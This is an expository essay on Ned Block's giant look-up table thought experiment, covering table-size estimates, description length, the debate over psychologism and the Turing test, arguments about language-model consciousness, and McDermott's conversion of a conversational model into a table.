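# The giant look-up table: systems with the same behaviour, how they could be built, and whether training could produce one

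## What the look-up table is and how large it would be

A giant look-up table is an imagined machine that matches the behaviour of a person, or of another complicated system, by storing an answer for every input it could ever receive. When an input arrives, the machine finds the matching entry and gives the stored answer, with no other computation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea to a passing remark by John McCarthy in 1956 and credits the first thorough analysis to the philosopher Ned Block in 1981. Block concluded from the table that behaviour alone is not enough for intelligence. Researchers who study how artificial systems could come to pursue goals have since asked how such a table could come to exist, and whether training would produce a table or a system that works out its answers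 by searching. The answers to both questions, and the size of the table, depend on exactly what the table has to match.

### Functions, procedures and tables

A function, in the mathematical sense, assigns one output to each input. An algorithm computes that output step by step, while a table lists the output for every input. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on consciousness, illustrates the difference with multiplication. A program can multiply two whole numbers between 1 and 100 on request, or a programmer can compute all 10,000 products beforehand and store them in a table indexed by the two numbers. Programmers sometimes use such tables when a function has few possible inputs and a program will call it often. Someone who typed in pairs of numbers and read off the products could not tell which program was running, except perhaps by its speed.

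A slightly richer example is a route planner for five towns, A to E. Six roads join them: A–C (2 miles), B–C (1), A–B (4), B–D (5), C–D (8) and D–E (3). Asked for the way from A to E, the planner generates the four routes that visit no town twice, adds up their lengths (11, 12, 13 and 16 miles), picks the shortest, and gives its first turn, which is towards C. There are 20 pairs of start and destination, so a table of 20 next turns gives the same directions without comparing any routes:

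| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | C | C | C | C |
| B | C | – | C | D | D |
| C | A | B | – | B | B |
| D | B | B | B | – | E |
| E | D | D | D | D | – |

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The planner is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through routes for one with a short total distance. The table is not an optimizer, although every turn it gives is the best one, because the definition depends on the algorithm a system runs and not on its input-output behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because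 its designer did the searching beforehand.

A system that is not a table need not be an optimizer. On this map, every shortest route runs along the line A–C–B–D–E, so a system could give all 20 correct turns by the rule "move one step along the line towards the destination". This rule is a heuristic. Unlike a table entry, it covers many inputs at once, and unlike the planner, it compares no candidates. Ordinary multiplication is also neither a table nor a search.

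### Systems with memory

The table of 20 turns works because the planner's answer depends only on the present question. Suppose a driver can also report a closed road with each question, and the planner treats that road as closed from then on. Asked for the way from B to D, the planner will usually answer "D", but it will answer "C" if someone reported three questions ago that the road from B to D had closed. To match the planner, a table must be indexed by the input history, which is everything the system has received so far, rather than by the present question alone.

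This is what makes the table giant. If the system can receive k different inputs on each turn, there are k histories of one turn, k^2 of two turns, and so on, so a table that covers T turns needs

k + k^2 + ... + k^T = k(k^T − 1)/(k − 1)

entries. When k is large nearly all of them belong to the last turn, and k^T is a good approximation to the whole. In the planner's case each input combines one of 20 questions with one of seven reports (no closure, or the closure of one of six roads), which makes k = 140. Five turns then need about 54 billion entries, for a map of five towns.

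The table could be smaller if the program also kept a running list of closed roads. The list has 64 possible states, and a table that gives an answer for each combination of list and question needs 1,280 entries. But this program also updates a record, so it no longer fits the definition. McDermott discusses the same shortcut for a program that holds a conversation. Suppose a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name back. A strict table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a programmer would rather store the name in a register and use one branch for all of them. McDermott rules out the register. He argues that anyone who adds such devices is doing artificial-intelligence research, and doing it badly, and can no longer support the claim that a trivial program could do the job.

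If the system is deterministic, the history can leave out its own replies. As McDermott points out, the inputs so far determine those replies, so storing them in the index adds nothing. A system that makes random choices can still have a table if somebody makes all those choices beforehand and records the results.

There must also be a time limit, since otherwise the input histories could grow forever and the table would be infinite. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, accepts this and replies that people have a limit too, because they die. His machine is designed to hold conversations in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed period, say an hour, and tries to tell which is which. He describes two versions. One stores every sensible conversation as a string of sentences, finds the strings that begin with the conversation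 so far, and picks one of them at random for its next line. The other stores a tree in which each thing the judge might type leads to one reply, and each reply leads to all the things the judge might type next. The tree fits the definition of a look-up table more closely, because it stores one output for each input history.

Whether the entries capture all of the behaviour depends on whether behaviour includes timing. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a machine that answered both at the same speed would reveal that it was not a person. McDermott therefore stores with each reply the times at which its characters should appear. He does not include the timing of the judge's typing, because the table would then need a separate entry for every rhythm in which a judge could type a given sentence.

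Block thinks a look-up table could cover all of a person's behaviour, not only typed sentences. If a device rounded off all input to the sense organs, finely enough that the rounding made no difference to the brain, only finitely many sequences of stimulation could occur in a finite time, and a table could list them. McDermott doubts that anyone has specified such a table. It should presumably contain only physically possible inputs, and working out which inputs are possible in a single hour might require listing the positions and momenta of all the atoms within a light-hour. He considers only typed conversation, as do the published estimates of the table's size.

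### Equivalence on all inputs and equivalence on the data

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output to every input in that set. A claim of equivalence is therefore unclear unless it specifies the set. Block specifies that the two systems he compares agree in both actual and potential behaviour, including what they would have done had their inputs been different. This requires a complete table, with an entry for every input history possible within the time limit.

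Machine learning involves a much smaller set of systems. In training, engineers specify an objective function that scores a system's outputs on a set of examples, called the training data. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters (in a neural network, a large collection of numbers) to improve the score. Nobody chooses the parameters individually or writes down the procedure they end up implementing. The learning algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the parameters. The system it produces may also be an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues would call a mesa-optimizer. A plainer name is "learned optimizer".

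A table on the data matches the original system only on the inputs that occur in training, or that the system actually receives. Suppose the training data for the route planner contain 12 of the 20 pairs. A table with those 12 entries reproduces the planner perfectly on them and has no output for the other eight. Each of the eight gaps could be filled with any of the four towns other than the start, which gives 4^8 = 65,536 possible complete tables. All of them agree with the planner on the data, but exactly one agrees with it on all 20 pairs.

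The distinction matters because a claim about one kind of table is easily mistaken for a claim about the other. A complete table for an hour of conversation would be far too large for the universe (see the figures below), but a table on the data needs at most one entry for each example, so it may still fit on a computer. Storing all of its training examples would not show that a computer could behave like a person in a conversation that nobody has had before.

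### How large a complete table would be

Block considers the table's size as an objection to his own argument. He takes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10^15 of these also make sense, and allows 100 of them in an hour's test. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and he thinks a counterexample to that claim works just as well if nobody could build it.

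The figure includes both speakers' sentences. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, a table indexed only by the judge's sentences needs about 10^750 entries. That table is vastly smaller but still far too large to build, which is typical of attempts to shrink these tables.

Yudkowsky's estimate is for a shorter and simpler exchange of twenty ten-word remarks in Basic English, a reduced form of English with 850 words. The exchange contains 200 words, so there are 850^200, or about 7.6 × 10^585, possible sequences, sensible or not. Here too, one can leave the table's own ten remarks out of the index, which reduces the count to 850^100, or about 8.7 × 10^292.

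McDermott calculates that a judge who can type 500 characters a turn, choosing from 94 visible characters and a space, has 95^500 possible inputs, or about 7.3 × 10^988. Almost all of these are gibberish, so he restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, with at most 85 words a turn, plus 40 characters for new words such as names and up to ten punctuation marks. He estimates that this leaves 3.3 × 10^367 inputs, though he calls the estimate extremely crude. He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, where a Planck length is about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres. Even if each reply took up only one cubic Planck length, the replies to the judge's opening remark alone would not fit in the observable universe.

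For a whole interview of about 50 exchanges, his preprint gives (10^367)^50, "or about 10^17,500" entries. This is an arithmetic error, since 367 × 50 is 18,350 and his assumptions therefore give 10^18,350 entries. He later raised the number of inputs per turn to 10^445, which would make the table larger still. The error doesn't affect his argument, although 10^18,350 is 10^850 times the printed figure, and that factor alone is larger than the number of entries in Yudkowsky's table.

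In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) asks how long a conversation a table could cover if it filled the universe. He counts far fewer conversations than McDermott does, because English is highly predictable and he allows it only one bit of information per character. At five characters a word and 200 words a minute, that comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Each further bit doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover, so the length it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage. A machine as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, could cover about 36.6 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would hold a thousand times as much, but this would add only about ten bits, or 0.6 seconds.

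Even this limit is too generous, because an answer stored billions of light-years away would not arrive in time. Shieber therefore requires that a signal be able to cross the machine's radius within the test, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

These estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, mostly because some allow any string of characters as an input, others any string of common words, and others only the sort of thing people are likely to say. In every case, a complete table for an hour's conversation would be far too large to fit in the universe. Block holds that this does not matter for his purpose.

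### Description length

A table can be measured by its number of entries or by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify it. Description length has the advantage of applying to procedures too. Take the 10,000 products again. If each answer may be any number from 1 to 10,000, writing it down takes log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, and the full list takes about 133,000 bits. A program that multiplies by repeated addition fits easily into 200 characters, or 1,600 bits at eight bits a character. The exact number depends on the programming language, but the program would be much shorter than the list in any reasonable language.

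Multiplication has a short description because it has a lot of structure, and most functions have none. There are about 2^133,000 ways to fill in a table of this shape, but fewer than 2^1601 programs of at most 1,600 bits, so all but a tiny fraction of the tables have no description that short. For a function picked at random, the list is about as short a description as there is. McDermott runs into the same problem in designing circuits. Recording a position in his table takes only the logarithm of the number of entries, which he puts at about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes (the corrected figure gives about 61,000 bits). But the circuitry that gets from each position to the next would cancel the saving, because a random function of n bits needs, on average, a number of logic gates that grows exponentially with n.

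A table can also be shorter than a program that gives the same answers. The five-town table has 20 entries with four possible answers each, so it fits in 40 bits, and no route planner is that short. On a large map, the planner is shorter. With 10,000 towns and three roads out of each, a table of next turns has almost 100 million entries and takes about 158 million bits, even if each entry only records which of the three roads to follow. The planner needs the map, whose 15,000 roads take about 550,000 bits if each is stored as two town names and a ten-bit length. The search procedure adds a few thousand bits, however many towns there are.

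A complete table for conversation can have a short description if a much smaller program converses in the same way. That program, plus a brief instruction to run it on every possible input history and write down the replies, specifies every entry. But a machine that answers by looking things up must contain the table itself, not just the instructions for producing it, and on McDermott's assumptions the table has 10^18,350 entries.

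## What Block's table was meant to show about intelligence

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a replacement for the question whether machines can think. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy remarked that someone could, in principle, build a machine that holds a ready-made, arbitrarily chosen answer for every input it might receive (cited in Shieber 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*). They saw this as a weakness in the test, because such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching what people ordinarily mean by the word.

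Block developed the same idea into an argument for what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

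### The definition Block attacks

Block first repairs the definition of intelligence he wants to refute, because a counterexample to a careless definition would prove little. If intelligence were simply passing the Turing test, it would make no sense to ask whether a machine that failed had failed for some irrelevant reason. Block therefore replaces passing the test with a disposition to pass it. This version still depends too much on the judge, since some judges would reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style and others would accept a stupid one. Block's example of a stupid machine that could be accepted is a two-hundred-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and giving stock replies to them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

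Block removes the judge by supposing that someone can define a "sensible" reply without using the notion of intelligence. He doubts that anyone can, and he regards the supposition as an enormous concession to behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways.

Block also replaces the disposition with a capacity, because a paralysed person, or one who thinks it wise to play dumb, still has the capacity to answer sensibly but is not disposed to. Intelligence, at least in conversation, is now defined as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. Block calls this the neo-Turing Test conception, and he thinks that the usual objections to behaviourism do not defeat it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, for example, objected to behaviourism by imagining people who feel pain and never show it, and it is just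 as easy to imagine people who show pain without feeling it. But it is hard to imagine a system that pretends perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

### The argument

Block offers the look-up machine as exactly such a pretender. He imagines a large team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, perhaps by asking themselves what his Aunt Bertha would say. Whether the machine searches a list of these conversations or follows the branches of a tree, it has a sensible reply ready for anything the judge may type. Block's verdict is that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument then runs as follows:

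1. If the definition is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up all its replies could have this capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the definition is wrong.
5. Since the machine's behaviour is in order, what disqualifies it must be the way it produces that behaviour. So psychologism is true.

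Step 5 concerns two systems with the same behaviour, and Block admits that the example falls slightly short of this because the sensible replies the programmers make up need not match any actual person's. He thinks the programmers could instead use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say, and that this would change nothing essential.

Step 5 also makes a modest claim, since psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just like humans but psychologists found that their minds worked quite differently. He says that the look-up machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which perhaps has to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more about it. But he does not think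 he has to, because one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

### Borrowed intelligence

Step 3 rests on a judgement about the machine, which several objections dispute. One objection might be that if the table's intelligence belongs to its programmers, the same is true of every machine. Block thinks it isn't. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people built it, just as children have their own although their parents helped to produce it. When the look-up machine makes a clever pun, by contrast, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

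Another objector accuses Block of giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. Both opponents face brilliant chess, although Jones is only carrying moves between them and got the method from a comic book. Anyone who had taken him for a genius would change their mind on learning how he did it. They could do so without redefining "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows that a performance can mislead.

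The chess story supports Block's claim that behaviour can mislead, but Jones, unlike the table, can play brilliantly only while both grandmasters stay in the room. Block draws the same contrast between his machine and a two-way radio. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear each question before answering it, while the table's programmers finished their work before the judge began asking questions. The table can therefore reply sensibly on its own, so it has the capacity that the definition requires.

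The machine's lack of intelligence also does not depend on its having copied anybody. Block says in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. The chess story does not support this claim, since an accidental table involves no grandmaster to copy, so Block has to rely on the judgement that looking up an entry is too simple a process to count as thinking. McDermott and Yudkowsky reject his use of the table for reasons that depend on where the table came from.

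Block also considers what he would say if human beings turned out to work like his machine. He might then have to admit that the machine was intelligent, if "intelligent" refers to whatever humans do when they think. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can grant that God would exist in that case and still be an atheist.

### Size and time

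A table covering an hour of conversation would not fit in the universe, but Block needs only a logically possible counterexample, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence. A defender could instead call the definition a law of human psychology, which only has to hold in worlds with human psychology. Block answers with a world in which matter is infinitely divisible, so that a machine could store the whole table in a space the size of a human head. That world might have different physics from ours but the same human psychology. The definition would be false there, so it cannot be a law of human psychology.

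Block adds that a less ambitious machine might be practical. People in long conversations misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine might match most people by combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. But he concedes that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, because "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence."

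Another objection concerns the table's fixed time limit. A table built for one hour has no replies for the second hour, while a person can go on talking. Block points out that people die, but he also considers a more careful version of the objection, which draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky says that people can understand sentences of any length, if one ignores interferences such as boredom, limited memory and death. In the same idealized sense, people could pass a Turing test of any length and the table could not. Block accepts this, but anyone who spells out the idealization has to say what would happen if a person's language mechanisms had unlimited memory and suitable motivation. A behaviourist cannot say this, because it describes the mind's internal parts. If one ignores only death, people may fail the test too, since a person who could never erase anything from long-term memory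 would eventually fill it up and stop being able to converse.

### Exponential growth

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised another objection in 1978, in response to an earlier version of the paper. The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a problem multiplies the resources needed to solve it. Dennett therefore proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids this explosion. The look-up machine is not intelligent by this definition, because each further exchange multiplies the size of its table.

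Block's main reply is that anyone who adopts this amendment has already accepted the psychologism he is defending, because it places a condition on how a system produces its replies. He also thinks the condition is badly formulated. If it requires only that a system postpone the explosion for long enough, a variant of his machine might satisfy it in a test of reasonable length. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not satisfy it, since human thinking may work only because the problems people face are short.

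Finally, Block suggests that a system could meet the condition and still not think. His example is a computer that stores the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a person's body and calculates how they move, from when light from the screen reaches the person's eyes until the fingers type a reply. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its work need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this computer would only be calculating the paths of particles to imitate someone's thinking. But he calls it only "arguably" unintelligent and says his case is incomplete. The example is much less persuasive than the table, because the calculation contains a stage for every stage of the person's thinking, while the table contains only the results.

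### A fault in the behaviour

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but denies step 5. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its internal processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that there may be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned.

This position requires some difference between the table's linguistic behaviour and a person's. Block considers one candidate, which is that a table recorded last year could not answer a question about the latest news. He replies that a castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years could not answer it either and would still be intelligent. The table's time limit is a better candidate. The table and the person agree up to the limit by stipulation, but only the person can continue beyond it. They therefore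 differ in behaviour only if the comparison includes conversations longer than the limit. If it does, a behaviourist can explain the verdict without looking inside the machine, but must then define intelligence by conversations too long for anyone to finish in a lifetime.

### Compactness as evidence

Shieber grants Block that the machine is logically possible, and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He asks instead what an observer may conclude after watching a machine pass. Under his own definition, the "compact conception", a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Block had called a condition of this sort ad hoc. Shieber disagrees because he thinks the condition captures exactly what was wrong with the table, which is that it had memorized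 its answers.

The condition concerns the inside of the machine, but Shieber argues that the test can still reveal whether a machine meets it. He borrows from theoretical computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions and accepts a small, known chance of error. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge picks k sequences at random, the chance that the machine replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). For 1,000 sequences this is below 1 in 10^27. (For 300 sequences Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula yields about 1 in 140 million.) A good result on a large enough sample is therefore strong evidence of a general capacity to reply sensibly.

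This provides the evidence for compactness, because a machine that memorizes its replies needs exponentially many of them to cover even half of the possible sequences. On the estimates Shieber used in 2006, such a machine could not handle about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech, even if it were as large as the universe. His later calculations, given above, lowered the limit further. Shieber (2007) gives a longer version of the argument in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, and offers it as a way to reconcile the philosophers' view that the test is hopelessly flawed with the feeling that only orneriness would make anyone deny that a machine that really passed is intelligent.

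The conclusion depends on the conditions of the test. If the judge asks only what judges usually ask, the questions are not a random sample, and a machine with a store of common conversations would do better than it should. Shieber himself points out that a machine could pass by acting as the judge in a second test and relaying the messages, as Jones did with the chess moves.

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) makes the case for compactness with a simpler task than conversation. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to return their sums. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and continues dividing this way for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on through the list, then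 copies out the sum printed there. Nobody would call this adding, but Book A has 10^200 entries and cannot exist. Book B contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for working through a column of digits and carrying to the next. It is small enough to memorize, and Levesque says that anyone who memorized it would have learned to add.

Both methods involve looking things up, so Levesque uses an intermediate case, Book C, to examine where adding begins. Book C comes with a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the person uses it to add the twenty numbers one after another. Levesque counts this as adding, in base ten billion instead of base ten, because the method extends easily to longer lists and longer numbers. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same device would give the answer in one step, and he would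 not call that adding. He argues that when a task is too large for a table of complete answers, the only option is to add, which means taking the numbers apart and combining partial results.

Levesque argues against John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers messages in Chinese by following a book of rules, without understanding them. Levesque concludes that no real book could let someone hold an unrestricted conversation in Chinese without teaching them the language. This step is less secure than the one about addition, because we know what procedures for adding look like, whereas Levesque admits that nobody can yet say what the book for Chinese would contain. He argues that if even sums are too complex to fake, conversation must be harder still.

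In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a similar reply that many critics made to Searle. They said that explaining how a compact program could pass the Turing test would require supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. It would mean that, of two programs with exactly the same behaviour, the small one is sentient and the exponentially large one is not, because of their sizes.

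Aaronson uses the table to make a more modest point. If two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious, a finite table could reproduce everything the other says. The claim that no computer could pass the Turing test is therefore false unless it is about the resources a computer would need. Someone could still conjecture that every program that passes must be exponentially inefficient, so that the table is essentially the best one can do. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and doubts that present mathematics could prove it even if it were true.

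These arguments do not refute Block's logical point, but they greatly reduce its practical importance. A machine that passed a long, well-conducted test in the actual universe would not be a complete table. It still might not be intelligent, because a more compact machine could produce the same behaviour in some other unintelligent way. Block tried to describe one such way with his particle calculator.

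### The table in arguments about consciousness

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) uses the table to argue that current large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not conscious. On his account, an experimenter tests a theory of consciousness by comparing the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience inferred independently from what the system says or does. When the experimenter substitutes a system with the same outputs but different workings, the inference stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified. If the prediction cannot change because it depends only on the outputs, no experiment could refute the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

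A look-up table has no internal dynamics and no flow of information between parts, so a theory that called it conscious could rely only on its outputs and would be trivial. Hoel connects the table to the language model through a network with a single layer between input and output. Such a network can approximate the model's outputs as closely as one likes, and a table can list the network's outputs. Any property that distinguishes the model from the table changes in one of these substitutions while the outputs stay the same, which falsifies any theory that relies on that property. Hoel assumes that some non-trivial theory of consciousness is true and concludes that the model is not conscious.

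He thinks the argument need not apply to people, because they keep learning, while a deployed language model stays fixed. A table that responds only to the present input cannot match a system that learns. But Block's table is indexed by the whole conversation, so it could match a learning system up to the table's time limit. To exempt people, he therefore needs a reason to exclude tables like Block's.

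Block's chess player also gives a reason to doubt the rule for falsifying theories. Hoel assumes that the inference about a system's experience stays the same whenever the outputs are the same. But anyone who learns how Jones chooses his moves will infer something different from them. If learning that a system is a table can also change what one should infer about its experience, a theory that distinguishes the table from the model could be right about both.

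Costa (2026), in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that the table has no behaviour from which to infer anything, because only a physical system produces observable outputs and nobody could build this one. He calculates that a table for Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes, would need 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. He therefore considers the comparison between table and model undefined, and argues that any system that did produce such outputs would need a non-trivial internal structure. He adds that Hoel allows a similar objection for humans by suggesting that a substitute for a human brain may turn out to be ill-defined.

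In a comment below the essay that is evidently his, Hoel rejects the demand for a machine that someone could build. He argues that if physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, they should start to doubt the theory even if the machine were too big to build. He also points out that the argument can use other substitutes for the model, such as the shortest program that computes the same function. That program can't be longer than the model's own, so Costa's storage figure doesn't count against it. In general, though, nobody knows how to find it.

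## How a complete table could be made without training

People could write the table's entries, or a program could generate them from a working model of a person. A random process could also produce the right entries by chance. In some games, a computer can work out the entries by starting from the final positions and going backwards. Block holds that the table's lack of intelligence does not depend on where its entries came from. Two of his critics disagree, and their objections concern the work needed before the table can answer its first question.

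### Writing the entries

Block's programmers do all the thinking before the test begins, using only their knowledge of English and a personality to imitate. McDermott argues that such a machine should not be entered in a Turing test, because the judge would really be talking to its programmers.

McDermott starts from an obvious case of cheating and turns it into Block's table one step at a time. At first there is no machine, and an actor at the other end of the line answers as Aunt Bertha would. He then replaces this actor with 10^367 actors, housed in an imaginary region with unlimited room, one for each remark the judge might type next. Each actor records a reply to one remark in advance. When the judge types a remark, the judge receives the reply recorded for it, and the actors begin preparing for the next turn. Staying two turns ahead takes about 10^734 actors, or fewer if they think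 very fast, and staying three turns ahead takes 10^1101. Eventually the actors are a whole interview ahead and have recorded every possible reply before the judge types anything, which gives Block's table.

In the early versions the judge is clearly talking to the actors, with a delay. McDermott thinks a longer delay cannot change this, because he sees no credible boundary, even a fuzzy one, between delays too short to change it and delays long enough to do so. The philosopher Richard Purtill argued similarly in 1971 that if a programmer wrote the machine's answers, both sets come from human beings, so the judge is right whichever set he picks as the human's.

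McDermott therefore adopts a ground rule that nobody may assume thinking beings made the table by acting out every conversation. His other two ground rules are that the table must be complete, with no registers or other shortcuts, and that both sides must leave open the possibility that a computer could model human thought.

His series of cases does contain a boundary, but it does not depend on the length of the delay. While the actors are only a few turns ahead, they have to learn what the judge has typed before they can continue. Once they have covered the whole interview, they no longer need to hear from the judge. Block relies on this difference when he says that his machine, unlike a two-way radio, has its own capacity to reply. The actors argument supports the claim that the replies express the authors' intelligence, which Block already accepts, but it does not show that the table lacks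 the capacity his counterexample needs.

### Converting a working model

The second method starts with a program that already behaves like the person. McDermott argues that much of cognitive science assumes such a program could exist, though he does not claim that one does. He also argues that if no computer could model a person, no computer could pass Turing's test and there would be little left to discuss. He leaves aside whether the model would have conscious experiences, but accepts that it has beliefs and other mental states if the person it models has them.

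The conversion uses a technique called loop unrolling. If a program uses a loop to repeat an instruction three times, a programmer can delete the loop and write the instruction three times instead. This makes the program longer, but it doesn't have to check whether to repeat the instruction. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, sometimes unroll loops to make a program run faster.

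A very small machine is enough to show how unrolling leads to a table. The machine receives one binary digit at a time and, after each digit, reports whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s. It keeps one bit of memory, which starts at "even" and flips whenever a 1 arrives. To convert it for a run of three digits, a programmer can proceed as follows:

1. Write out the machine's loop three times.
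2. At each point where the machine reads a digit, split the program into one branch for 0 and another for 1.
3. In each branch, the digit and the memory bit now have known values. Work out the report and replace the calculation with an instruction to print it.
4. Turn the nested branches into a single list of "if" statements, each of which tests all the digits received so far.

The result has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries:

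| Digits received | Histories with the report "odd" | Histories with the report "even" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 01, 10 | 00, 11 |
| 3 | 001, 010, 100, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |

The table doesn't need the memory bit, because each entry already takes account of it. The original program is the same size however long the run is, while a table for 20 digits needs 2^21 − 2 (2,097,150) entries.

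McDermott proves a theorem that extends this procedure to a model of Aunt Bertha. He writes the model as a loop that reads the judge's remark, uses a store of beliefs to choose a reply, updates the store, and starts again. To make sure the unrolling ends, he adds an upper limit on the time remaining. Each pass through the loop reduces this limit by the time the reply takes plus the shortest time in which the judge could have typed the remark. He then creates a branch for every remark the judge might make, works out the reply in each branch, and repeats this until no time is left. The final program is a list of "if" statements that corresponds exactly to the look-up table.

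The theorem assumes that a single fast processor can do the work of many slower ones running in parallel, and that nothing except the clock interrupts the conversation. It also requires the set of possible remarks to be finite, which it is because the judge's typing is limited.

During the conversion, every branch has its own copy of Aunt Bertha's beliefs. Each copy may include her husband's name, Herb, and some will include the judge's name, Pradeep. Once the program has worked out every reply that these facts could affect, it can discard them, just as the smaller conversion discards the memory bit.

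McDermott says this conversion is mindless because it only applies rules for rewriting programs. He therefore thinks it produces the table without breaking his rule against acting out every conversation. But step 3 requires someone or something to work out the reply for every history. Building the converted machine for three digits takes 14 such calculations, although any one run uses only three of the results. For Aunt Bertha, the conversion has to calculate how the model would react at every point in every possible interview.

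If the model thinks when it talks to a real judge, it presumably also thinks when the conversion makes it perform the same calculations on the same remarks. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion about a table computed from a specification of a human brain. He says making the table would create enormous numbers of people, some in extreme pain and most driven mad by nonsensical inputs. McDermott can avoid the claim about pain because he leaves conscious experience aside, but the conflict with his own rule is harder to avoid. He excluded the actors because a table should not merely relay the mental states of other beings. Yet he grants that the model has mental states, and the conversion has to run the model even if it rewrites the program mindlessly.

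### Where the conversion could lose intelligence

McDermott mainly asks at what point in the conversion an intelligent program would stop being intelligent. Its behaviour never changes, and he finds no plausible point at which it would lose its mental states. He concludes that if the original model has mental states, so does the table. The only difference is that the table runs for a very short time before someone has to restart it.

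Several objections concern something the table has supposedly lost. One is that the table never returns to an earlier state. McDermott replies that hardly any complex computation does. Another is that a restarted table will repeat a conversation if the judge types the same remarks. He replies that any program will do this if someone resets it completely.

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the table to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore does not fully understand what a square root is. McDermott thinks this comparison treats one part of the machine, the part that does the looking up, as a person. Every computer contains parts that look up instructions, and nobody takes those parts' lack of understanding as evidence about the whole program. The converted table has states that correspond to Aunt Bertha remembering three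 arithmetic problems, but none that corresponds to her remembering having looked up the answers. People likewise do not remember sending signals from one part of the brain to another.

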